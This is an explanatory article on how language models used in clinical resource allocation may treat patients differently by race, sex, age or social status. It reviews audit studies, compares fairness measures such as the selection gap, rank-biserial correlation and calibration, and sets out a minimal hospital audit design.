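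The audit of open models made a more controlled comparison by retesting a model after fine-tuning it on nurses' urgency levels. When substance use was added, the fine-tuned model rated 2.6% of cases less urgent and 5.1% more urgent, so the net effect was now a slight increase in urgency. Since the added detail was the same, its effect depended on the model's training. That doesn't prove the new ratings are correct, because the nurses' own habits may have skewed the levels they assigned.

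A hospital could look for both faults in its own past records. To check the model, it could compare patients who had a label, such as "frequent visitor", with patients who looked equally ill but did not. If the labelled patients deteriorated just as often and the model still ranked them lower, it was giving the label too much weight. To check the records, clinicians could review a sample of charts and decide whether each "refused" or "non-compliant" fairly described what had happened. Correcting an unfair entry would also help the patient when another doctor reads it.

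## Does social status change who gets an organ, a bed or a care package?

When two equally ill patients need the same resource, a language model may choose between them by social status, and in the largest test it favoured patients with less money and influence. Hospitals have often made the opposite mistake. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, cite research on "VIP syndrome", in which wealthy, famous or well-connected patients get faster access or different care. The evidence on models comes from simulated decisions, not real allocations of organs, beds or care packages.

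### One place for two equally needy patients

On 8 October 2025, Gandhi and Balas asked OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest to choose between pairs of invented patients in seven situations. These included allocating a place on a complex-care team, a faster specialist appointment and a support package from a hospital's charitable foundation. None involved organs or intensive-care beds. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patients differed in eight other attributes, which gave 8,748 possible profiles. Pairing off these profiles in each situation produced 30,618 choices.

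| Attribute | Compared with | Change in the chance of selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White | Indigenous +30.7, Black +16.3, Asian +12.8 |
| Occupation | Hourly or service work | High-status job −19.5, unemployed −2.6 |
| Link to the hospital's leaders | None | Friend −19.4, acquaintance −6.8 |
| Donations | None | Major donor −18.0, small regular donor −2.8 |
| Public profile | Unknown | Large following −16.1, known locally −5.8 |
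| Gender | Man | Non-binary +10.0, woman +6.8 |
| Age | 60 | 90 years −8.9, 30 years +0.4 |
| Appearance | Casual | Dishevelled +3.8, professional −1.7 |

Two patients with the same attributes would each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Describing one of them as Indigenous instead of White raised that patient's chance to 80.7%, while describing one as having a high-status job instead of hourly work lowered it from 50% to 30.5%. Only the difference between ages 30 and 60 could easily have been random.

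The model did not consistently favour worse-off patients. Unemployed patients did slightly worse than hourly workers, and 90-year-olds did worse than 60-year-olds even though the instructions ruled out a poorer prognosis. Some of the penalty for a high-status job may have been reasonable. It was largest for the foundation's support package, where an hourly worker may well have had the better claim to the money because the instructions equalised clinical need but not financial need. But the penalty appeared in all seven situations, including the specialist appointment.

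### The first patient on the page

The model chose Patient A, the one described first, in 76.6% of comparisons. That is 26.6 percentage points above an even split, a bigger effect than that of any attribute in the table except being Indigenous. A hospital that listed its patients alphabetically could disadvantage those whose surnames come later in the alphabet.

Gandhi and Balas used a regression to remove the order effect, instead of the most direct method, which is to show every pair twice with the patients swapped. The regression estimated each attribute's effect separately for Patient A and Patient B, and allowed the preference for Patient A to differ between situations. They used it to predict how often the language model would choose, say, a Black patient over an otherwise identical White one in each position, and averaged the two predictions. If these were 95% when the Black patient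 came first and 40% when he came second, the average would be 67.5%, or 17.5 percentage points above an even chance.

Because the researchers paired the profiles at random, the preference for Patient A is unlikely to explain which attributes helped or hurt. The exact sizes of the effects depend on how well the regression fits, and they look very different as odds ratios, the paper's other measure. The odds of selection were 16.5 times as high for Indigenous patients as for White ones, which would mean a 94% chance of being chosen over a White patient if order made no difference. The balanced estimate is lower because the preference for the first patient often outweighed the attribute.

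### What does a tie-break show?

Gandhi and Balas accept that forcing gpt-5-chat-latest to choose between otherwise equal patients probably inflated their results. The model could not declare a tie, draw lots or pass the decision to a clinician, so even a slight preference could settle every case.

The format of a test can affect whether a model's preference is visible. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a non-medical experiment, had models choose between two otherwise identical requests from people of different regions and academic ranks. GPT, Gemini and Claude favoured requesters they perceived as disadvantaged, while two small open models favoured those from richer regions. In a pilot study, the models judged one request at a time and approved all of them, so no preference was visible.

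The priority scores suggest that gpt-5-chat-latest did more than break ties. As well as choosing between two patients, it scored each from 0 to 100, and it could apparently have given both the same score. But being Black instead of White raised a patient's score by 12.9 points on average, and having a high-status job lowered it by 16.7. The model gave the scores and the choice in the same reply, though, so it may have adjusted the scores to match its choice.

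A hospital could add "equal priority" to the possible answers, but it can't rely on a model to use that option. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested hardly ever flipped a coin to allocate a kidney, while those in the later study of blame decided randomly in most trials. Ordinary software would be more reliable if it drew lots or went by arrival time whenever two patients' scores fell within an agreed margin.

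Ties are common in some kinds of care. Several patients in a full waiting room will share an ESI level, and the hospital needs some way to choose who goes first. It could defensibly adopt and publish a rule that favours the more disadvantaged patient. But gpt-5-chat-latest seems to have applied a rule that also favours patients who look dishevelled and disfavours those who are 90, and it's hard to imagine a hospital publishing that.

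### Choosing one patient or ranking fifteen

Organ allocation usually requires a ranked list, because candidates higher up get offers sooner. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro with real records from the US transplant system. Each of 20 kidneys had its own set of 15 candidates, all compatible with it in blood type, height and weight. The models either chose one candidate or ranked all 15. The researchers repeated both tasks with those three medical facts hidden. They presented each set in three random orders and ran each order five times, which gave 300 answers per model for each version of a task.

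They used Borda scores, which come from voting theory, to compare groups across whole rankings. The candidate in place *k* out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points, so with three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose a model ranks Ana, Ben and Cal four times, twice in the order Ana, Ben, Cal and twice in the order Ben, Cal, Ana. Ana and Ben each come first twice, so they tie on first places. But Ana's average score is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, while Ben's is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5, because he never falls below second place.

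With 15 candidates, Borda scores run from 14 down to 0 and average 7. The study had 300 candidates in total and 300 answers per version, so a group chosen in proportion to its size would come first as many times as it has members. Each cell below gives the number of times a group came first, then its average Borda score.

| Group (members) | Claude, facts shown | Claude, facts hidden | GPT-4o, facts shown | GPT-4o, facts hidden |
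|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (123) | 121 / 6.30 | 49 / 6.38 | 120 / 6.53 | 54 / 6.33 |
| Black (90) | 114 / 7.47 | 108 / 7.12 | 95 / 7.12 | 115 / 7.21 |
| Hispanic (60) | 44 / 8.07 | 101 / 7.39 | 59 / 7.69 | 106 / 7.69 |
| Asian (25) | 21 / 5.96 | 42 / 8.35 | 22 / 6.71 | 25 / 7.58 |
| Men (204) | 207 / 6.93 | 191 / 6.63 | 195 / 6.95 | 193 / 6.72 |
| Women (96) | 93 / 7.16 | 109 / 7.78 | 105 / 7.14 | 107 / 7.58 |

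The two tasks can give opposite impressions of the same model. With the medical facts shown, Claude chose Hispanic candidates first 44 times, fewer than the 60 expected from their share of the candidates, but it gave them the highest average score of the four ethnic groups in the table. Hiding the medical facts cut GPT-4o's first choices of White candidates by more than half but barely changed their average score.

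Murray and colleagues write that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the medical facts were hidden. Their detailed results show this for Claude and GPT-4o but the reverse for Gemini. Gemini's two sets of Borda scores may have been swapped by mistake, which would explain the mismatch, so the table above leaves Gemini out.

These gaps are weak evidence of bias. The candidates also differed in age, tissue type, waiting time and home state, so this was not a counterfactual swap. The models often cited waiting time and distance from the donor as reasons, so a group whose members lived nearby would rank higher even if a model ignored race. Blood type can also affect the ranking of compatible candidates. For one kidney, all three models put the two candidates with type AB last, perhaps because people with type AB can accept a kidney from a donor of any blood type and so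 have more chances of a transplant.

The 300 answers also come from only 20 kidneys, each run 15 times. If a model picks the same person every time, one kidney produces 15 first choices. Claude's shortfall of 16 for Hispanic candidates could therefore come from about one kidney. The drop in its first choices of White candidates, from 121 to 49, would take about five kidneys, so it is harder to dismiss.

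In a separate test, the models had to decide whether a kidney and a candidate matched, using stated rules on blood type, height and weight. Claude recognised only half of the compatible pairs, GPT-4o 88% and Gemini 96%, though all three models are now old. A candidate wrongly rejected at this stage would never be ranked. A few lines of ordinary software could apply the same rules without error.

### The same fact at a different moment

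A social detail can also count for more or less depending on when the model learns it. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) presented four models with two patients. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B. Success would give either patient about 20 QALYs, so the expected gain was 17 QALYs for Person A and 16.5 for Person B. The researchers told the models to focus on clinical considerations.

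After a model answered, the researchers added a single fact, for example that Person A had no dependants and Person B was a primary caregiver. They sent it either as a new message in the same conversation, where the model could see its first answer, or together with the original case in a fresh conversation.

GPT-5-mini recommended Person B more often when it learned that Person B was a caregiver. The share of runs recommending Person B rose by 81.2 percentage points when the model learned this in the same conversation, and by 2.5 points in a fresh one. For a lower-income background, the increases were 63.7 and 2.5 points. The larger figures seem to be averages that include some harder versions of the case, which the fresh-conversation test left out, so the true gap between the two settings may be greater.

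The researchers made 32 such comparisons, one for each of eight attributes in each of the four models. The two formats gave significantly different results in 16. In 11 of these, the model moved further towards Person B when it could see its earlier answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly did the opposite, as if it were sticking to its first answer.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that a new message implies its contents matter, because otherwise nobody would have sent it. Asking again did not systematically shift the models' answers when the new message only gave odd or even case numbers or repeated the case word for word. When the researchers made Person A the caregiver instead, the models tended to move towards Person A. More emotive wording, such as "disadvantaged background", often strengthened the effect. With this wording, GPT-5-mini switched to Person B in more than 88% of runs for all three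 attributes tested.

A hospital could reasonably decide whether or not to give caregivers priority, but no sensible rule would give it only when staff add that a patient is a caregiver after the first assessment. Such late additions could easily happen, because records change constantly as results arrive and clerks correct forms. An auditor who tested GPT-5-mini only in fresh conversations would find almost nothing wrong, and the hospital might then use the model in ongoing ones.

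The study also helps show how far a social detail can outweigh a medical one, which Gandhi and Balas could not test because their patients were always equal. The shifts were smaller when Person A's advantage was 1.25 QALYs, and there was no meaningful shift at 5. Social details therefore seem most dangerous when patients would benefit by similar amounts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift in brief checks with the two most influential attributes, but these checks were too narrow to rule out bias in those models.

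### Summaries that make a need look smaller

A council sets each person's home care hours separately, but from a limited budget, and the assessor may start from a summary of long case notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries describe men and women in the same way. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, used Llama 3 to create a version of each with the person's sex swapped, and had four models summarise both versions.

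Llama 3's summaries did not differ significantly between the sexes, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. It used "despite" more often for women, typically to report that a woman was coping despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found almost no invented diagnoses, so Gemma was mainly leaving out women's problems.

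Suppose a care manager has 20 hours of help a week left for two people whose case notes are identical except for their sex. In the summaries of those notes, Mr Smith is "unable to wash or dress himself", while Mrs Smith "requires assistance" and "manages well despite poor mobility". If the manager gives him 12 hours and her eight, she gets two hours less than she would from an equal split, although nothing in her summary was false. She may also wait longer for a visit if the manager uses the summaries to decide whose case is urgent.

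Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone than its summaries of women. Councils allocate care by need, so a more negative description can bring more help. In a job reference, the same tone would be bias against men, and an auditor might wrongly interpret it the same way in these summaries.

Rickman measured wording, not hours of care. The overall difference was modest, with about 5% more physical-health terms in the men's summaries than in the women's. An assessor who visits Mrs Smith may see what the summary left out, though Rickman doubts that a visit would entirely correct the first impression. The Gemma and Llama versions tested were small models from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about current products. Even so, a council can't assume that two similar models will treat its residents alike.

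Councils may soon face that choice more often. On 20 November 2026, the British government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which is non-statutory guidance for England. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) presents this guidance as part of a drive to bring AI tools into more care services.

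The contents of a care plan can also vary. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a hypothetical heart patient who became upset after a nurse failed to insert a drip. They varied only the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to their surroundings, and plans for older patients were 62% more likely to mention family support. Involving relatives may be good advice, but it could also become a substitute for paid help.

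### Patients without insurance

The three Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested did not favour poorer patients. Across 19 diagnostic cases, they recommended sending patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often when they had no health insurance, and 0.8 points more often when they had a low income. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, and one model, Qwen, accounted for most of it. The models recommended scans equally often for all groups.

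Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra referrals may be refusals of treatment, reflecting hospitals' reluctance to take patients who may not be able to pay. The data can't confirm this, because a referral may also lead to better or cheaper care. If they are right, the models learned a practice that a hospital might follow but would be unlikely to defend on medical grounds.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gandhi and Balas, whose model penalised privileged patients. The studies differ in their models and countries, and also in their tasks. Liu and colleagues gave their models one patient at a time, so the answers may have depended on what that patient could afford. When a model compares two patients side by side, its answer may instead depend on who is worse off. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same patients both singly and in pairs.

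### How close is this to real decisions?

Murray and colleagues used real transplant records, and Rickman used real care notes, but neither studied a decision that affected the people described. Murray and colleagues note that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced in 2024 that it was exploring language models for organ allocation.

The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* describes an experiment that came closer to the way transplant teams decide. A language model played a surgeon, a liver specialist, a cardiologist and a social worker on a selection committee. It identified reasons against a transplant with 98.4% accuracy and predicted death within six months with 94.9% accuracy. But it missed some important problems, including severe heart and lung disease and a lack of social support. When few patients die, a model can also achieve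 high accuracy by predicting that everyone will survive.

*A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* uses a model to study transplant decisions rather than make them. Liver transplant teams assess a patient's support at home and history of substance use, but often record them only in free-text notes. A language model can turn those notes into data that researchers can use to examine how social circumstances affect who gets a transplant.

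Selection committees can be biased too, so their decisions are not a neutral standard. According to *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, studies of liver transplantation have found bias in decisions about listing Black patients and disparities in the ratings of patients' social circumstances. A model given those ratings would rely on judgements that may already be unfair. To find out whether the model reduces or worsens the unfairness, a transplant centre could run it alongside the committee without showing anyone its answers, then compare which patients each would have listed.

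## How can one measure whether a ranking is unfair?

A transplant centre that compared a model's list with its committee's would probably find some groups higher on one list than on the other. It would then need a way to tell whether either list was unfair. Researchers have several measures of unfairness, which can give conflicting results for the same ranking.

### Four measures

Suppose a model scores every patient in two groups, A and B, and a hospital gives its *k* places to the patients with the highest scores.

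| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Average score gap | Mean score in A − mean score in B |
| Selection gap | (A's selected patients ÷ all A's patients) − (B's selected patients ÷ all B's patients) |
| Gap among qualified candidates | The same calculation, counting only patients who meet the criterion for a place |
| Rank-biserial correlation | (Cross-group pairs in which A's patient ranks higher − those in which B's does) ÷ all cross-group pairs |

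A cross-group pair is one patient from A and one from B. Each measure is zero when there is no difference between the groups on that measure and positive when A does better. The average score gap and the rank-biserial correlation use the whole list, as Borda scores do. The other two depend on how many places there are.

In the two rankings below, the hospital has two beds and four patients in each group.

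| | Scores in A | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 80, 79, 78, 3 | 62, 61, 59, 58 |
| Second ranking | 90, 88, 40, 38 | 66, 65, 63, 62 |

In the first ranking, both groups average 60, so the average score gap is zero. But A's patients take both beds, so the selection gap is 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5. The patient who scored 3 lowers A's average but doesn't change how many beds A gets. The rank-biserial correlation is also 0.5. Three of A's patients rank above all four of B's, which makes 12 of the 16 pairs, and the fourth ranks below all of B's, which makes the other 4, so the correlation is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5.

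In the second ranking, both groups average 64 and A again gets both beds. Two of A's patients rank above everyone in B and two rank below everyone in B, so the rank-biserial correlation is (8 − 8) / 16 = 0. Both whole-list measures therefore show no difference between the groups, even though B gets no beds.

With four beds, the second ranking gives each group two, and the selection gap disappears. With six, B gets four and A gets two, so the gap becomes −0.5. The same scores can favour either group or neither, depending on the number of beds. A hospital therefore has to test a model at the cut-off it will use, or at several if the number of free beds varies.

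The selection gap doesn't account for who needed a bed. Suppose that in the first ranking, the patients who needed one were A's top three and B's top two. The gap among qualified candidates would be 2/3 − 0/2, or about 0.67, which is larger than the selection gap of 0.5. If only A's top two had needed a bed, the selection gap would still be 0.5, but nobody in B would have been denied a bed they needed. Measuring the gap among qualified candidates requires knowing who needed a bed, and hospital records contain only proxies for need.

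### How well do the measures predict who gets a place?

In their 2024 study of job applicants and student essays, Cyberey and colleagues tested how closely several such measures track real gaps in selection across ten models. For the hiring task, they put names typical of eight groups (four racial groups, each divided by sex) on the résumés and ran 1,800 simulated selections with one candidate from each group. The essays were by native English speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories.

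They also tested two measures of how far apart the groups' whole score distributions are. Neither measure shows which group scored higher. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the gaps in who was selected.

| Measure | Hiring: selection gap | Hiring: gap among qualified | Essays: selection gap | Essays: gap among qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
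| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Only the rank-biserial correlation did well throughout. In the hiring task, the other measures often rated a more biased model as fairer than a less biased one, so an employer who relied on them could have chosen the more biased model. These measures also understated the harm to white women. The average score gap remained a poor predictor of the selection gap as the number of places increased from one to five, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.19.

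The rank-biserial correlation succeeds partly because it and the selection gap both depend on the order of the candidates. It can still fail, as the second ranking above shows. It seems most useful when nobody yet knows how many places there will be.

These tasks aren't medical, and the models are old. In triage, many patients share an ESI level, so an audit has to include the rule for breaking ties.

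### Rating, ranking and sharing money

The form of the question put to a model can matter as much as the choice of measure. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, guided by 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and signalled each person's race and sex only through a name. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in groups of two to five, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each group.

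When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave slightly higher scores to people with Black (+0.09 points), Hispanic (+0.06) and Asian (+0.05) names than to people with White names. When they ranked requests side by side, people with Asian names placed an average of 0.067 places below those with White names. People with Hispanic names placed 0.044 places below, though that difference could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black names. An auditor who used only ratings would conclude that the models favoured Asian claimants, and one who used only rankings would conclude the opposite.

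These effects are tiny. Falling 0.067 of a place behind is equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The models also rated requests singly but ranked them in groups, so the comparison can't show whether the switch from rating to ranking or the grouping reversed the result. But the reversal makes it more plausible that format explains some of the conflict between the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose models saw one patient at a time, and those of Gandhi and Balas, whose model chose between two. In those studies, though, it was the side-by-side comparison that favoured disadvantaged people.

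For the money task, Lukk used obvious and disguised groups of requests. The requests in an obvious group were identical except for the names. In a disguised group, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that every race or sex appeared equally often with every story.

| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split when race varied (median model) | 100% of groups | 2% |
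| Equal split when sex varied (median model) | 100% of groups | 28% |
| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average sex gap | $25 | $102 |

Most models gave everyone the same amount when only the names differed. The clearest exception was Grok 4.20, which gave equal amounts in about a third of the obvious race tests. The race gap was more than three times as large in the disguised tests, but at $121 it was still only about 5% of the average share when four people divide $10,000.

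The dollar figures average the size of each model's gap, regardless of direction. If one model favoured White names by $100 and another disfavoured them by $100, the average would be $100, so the figures don't show which group lost money. Random variation also pushes such an average above zero. The amounts vary more when the stories differ, so some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be due to random variation.

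Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an obvious test as an audit, or may have learned to split equally from similar tests in their training data. Equal shares may also be the right answer when nothing relevant differs. In any of these cases, a test that shows a model two patients who differ only by race may understate how unfairly it would rank a real list of patients. Most of the triage audits are less prone to this problem because they show the model one version of a patient at a time.

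The reason a person needed help made a much larger difference. In one set of requests, the person couldn't get to work and had fallen behind on rent because their car had been in an accident, had broken down after they put off repairs, or had crashed in an incident that led to a drink-driving charge. One version added that the drink-driver had started counselling. Across all such scenarios, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves through an ordinary choice. Those people in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People who had taken steps to put things right received $795 more on average, but Grok 4.20 raised that average by giving them $3,508 more. Without Grok 4.20, the average would be roughly $590.

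With five people sharing the money, $469 is almost a quarter of an average share. But this figure comes from obvious tests, while the $121 race gap comes from disguised ones. In a subset of disguised tests, the median model gave people whose need had an outside cause only $165 more than people who had caused their own need. The difference rose to $381 when the prompt asked who was most deserving. The preference appeared in nearly every model and task, but its size depended heavily on the wording.

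This is hard to reconcile with the kidney experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, in which most models chose at random rather than penalise a patient for a past habit. Lukk's models could have split the money equally, but the median model did so in only 3% of the obvious tests that varied the cause. One difference is that Hosseini and colleagues' prompts stated that both patients had stopped and would do equally well. Lukk's models may have treated money as less useful to someone who was still drinking. If so, a model that passed a test on transplants might still penalise patients with addictions when a care service used it to divide its budget.

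Lukk did not compare the models with people given the same requests, and wherever possible suppressed the extended reasoning that some models can do before answering. Names are also a weak signal of race. The results show that the format can change an audit's conclusion, but not how any of these models would divide a hospital's resources.

### Why some measures cannot all be satisfied

Two other requirements seem reasonable for any medical risk score. It should be calibrated within each group, and it should have equal error rates, meaning that the model misses the same share of sick patients, and wrongly flags the same share of well ones, in each group. A model generally can't meet both requirements when the illness is more common in one group.

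Suppose a triage tool flags patients who are likely to become critically ill. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In group A, 400 will become critically ill, compared with 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Become critically ill | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who become ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill patients missed | 20% | 20% |
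| Share of other patients wrongly flagged | 13.3% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of ill patients. But a patient who will stay well is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in A as in B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that makes this unavoidable:

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

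Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged patients who become ill, and *m* is the share of ill patients the tool misses. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* is different, the false alarm rates must differ.

The hospital could cut A's false alarm rate to 5% while keeping *v* at 80%, but the tool could then flag only 150 of A's patients. It would catch 120 of the 400 who become ill and miss the other 70%. Alternatively, a better test for A might catch the same 320 with only 30 false alarms. Flagged patients would then have a 91% risk in A and an 80% risk in B, which would give staff a reason to treat the two groups differently.

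Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition (*x*), and the same average in both for people who don't (*y*). In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate (*p*), so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

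Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, and its defenders replied that its scores were well calibrated. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A false alarm in court can bring a harsher penalty, whereas in triage it usually brings the patient faster care and harms whoever has to wait longer. A hospital may therefore care more about missed illness than about false alarms, and could reasonably accept the numbers in the table.

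The conflict is milder when the groups are similar. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that many models can satisfy several of these measures to within five points if base rates differ by no more than about ten points. In the example above, lowering A's base rate to 30% would cut its false alarm rate to 8.6%, which is within five points of B's. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that measures of how much each group benefits can also conflict when they compare the benefit with different baselines.

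### Equal need, unequal information

Equal base rates don't guarantee an acceptable ranking when places are limited. According to *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), standard methods of choosing a cut-off assume that everyone above it can get help. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) analyse what happens when not everyone above the cut-off can get help, and when the model has better information about one group than the other.

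Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need a specialist appointment. Patients in A have long medical records, so the model can pick out 100 people with a 90% chance of needing an appointment. Patients in B have almost no records, so the model gives each of them a 20% chance. Both sets of scores are calibrated. If there are 100 appointments and the model fills them in order of risk, A gets all of them.

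| Rule | Appointments for A | Appointments for B | People in need who get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Equal share of those in need | 18 | 82 | About 33 |

The third rule, which closes the gap among qualified candidates, reaches little more than a third as many people in need as the first, because it has to give out most of B's appointments almost at random. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from this rule has no upper limit in such settings. They propose a version that compares each group's result with what it could have been if that group had received every appointment. In this example, giving every appointment to A would reach 90 people in need, and giving them all to B would reach only 20, so the new rule would reduce the total number reached by much less.

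It is debatable whether that is fairer. It takes B's thin records as given, although they may exist because people in B couldn't get appointments in the past. Under the stricter rule, the hospital can't use thin records as an excuse, but the rule disadvantages today's patients in A because of the missing information.

### Choosing a measure is a value judgement

Each measure fits some principles of allocation better than others. A hospital that wants equal shares for every group should look at the selection gap, while a hospital that gives priority to need should look at the gap among qualified candidates. A hospital that wants the most benefit from its beds will care most about calibration, because a bed does less good if the scores overstate one group's risk. Mathematics doesn't determine which of these aims to choose. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical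 one", and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) similarly leaves the people affected to make a difficult choice between measures.

The best measure for one resource may be a poor one for another. For example, requiring a zero selection gap between people in their thirties and people in their seventies would make little sense for stroke beds, because strokes are much more common in the older group.

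Comparing a model's accuracy across groups can also mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups that differ in health. Suppose a model is right about 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, whatever the patient's group. If 20% of A's cases and 50% of B's are borderline, it will be right about 88% of A and 77.5% of B. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting the cases so that both groups have a similar mix, and comparing again. If the gap disappears, the mix of cases explains it. The outcome may still be unfair, because B may have more borderline cases as a result of poorer access to care.

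A hospital should choose its measure and the largest gap it will tolerate before it sees any results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure the model passes, such as the calibration check by Young and Matthews that DeepSeek passed.

### A minimal audit

Suppose an emergency department wants to know whether a model moves women down its queue. It could take a few hundred of its past cases, leave out those in which sex changes the likely diagnosis, and write a male and a female version of each remaining case. It also needs a version that states no sex, and one that keeps the original sex but changes the wording slightly.

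Comparison with a reworded version matters because models react to almost any edit. When Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions (*Compared to What?*, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. They also re-examined triage questions that Gourabathina and colleagues had used to test changes of gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and none of the five involved gender. The paraphrase has to change about as many words as the change being tested, because longer edits change more answers. The paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make a real bias harder to detect.

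The department then has to run every version several times. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same 16 invented cases ten times each. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, although the researchers had not defined "caution". Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted the rate. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* dropped one model from its bias tests because the model gave consistent answers in only 3.72% of cases.

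A flip rate no higher than this background noise doesn't show that a model is fair. Suppose a model sends the male version of a borderline patient to intensive care in 60% of runs and the female version in 50%. Two runs of the same version disagree 49% of the time on average, and a male and a female run disagree 50% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the difference between these disagreement rates is always the square of the real effect, which here is the gap between 60% and 50%, so 0.1² = 0.01. A disadvantage of ten percentage points for women therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

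Counting the flips in each direction works much better. In 100 such pairs, only the male version would get intensive care about 30 times, and only the female version about 20 times. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, can check whether such a difference is larger than chance would produce. The audit needs enough cases for this. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that, with noise of 8.7% and no effect of sex, it would take about 289 cases to get even 25 changed pairs.

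Most models have a "temperature" setting that controls randomness. At zero, it should make the model choose the most likely next word every time. Using zero removed all disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through an online service. Either way, the department should test the settings it will use with patients, because a model may make different decisions at a different setting.

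An audit also needs to distinguish finding no bias from ruling it out. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares each estimate with the models' noise and with an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researchers treat as too small to matter. If the whole plausible range lies inside the margin, the auditor can report that any bias is negligible; otherwise, the audit was too small to tell whether it is.

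So far, the audit has tested patients one at a time. To test the real cut-off, the department can rebuild the queues from past shifts, with the patients who were waiting and the rooms that were free. It then changes one patient's sex, has the model rank the queue again, and records whether that patient still gets a room. Repeating this for every patient shows how many rooms women lose and gain. It also catches changes in a score that are too small to alter a yes-or-no answer but large enough to move a patient below the cut-off. The department should do this for both quiet and busy shifts and apply its usual rule for ties.

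Finally, staff can check whether women deteriorated more often than men the model gave the same priority. If they did, the model underrated the women's risk. Past outcomes are imperfect evidence, since a patient who got a room quickly may have stayed well because of it, and a missed illness may not be in the records.

Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness depends on how using a model affects patients, which old records can't show. The department could first run the model without letting staff see its answers. It could then introduce the model on some shifts but not others, and compare how long women and men with similar symptoms waited and how many got worse.

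## What reduces unfair allocation, and what fails?

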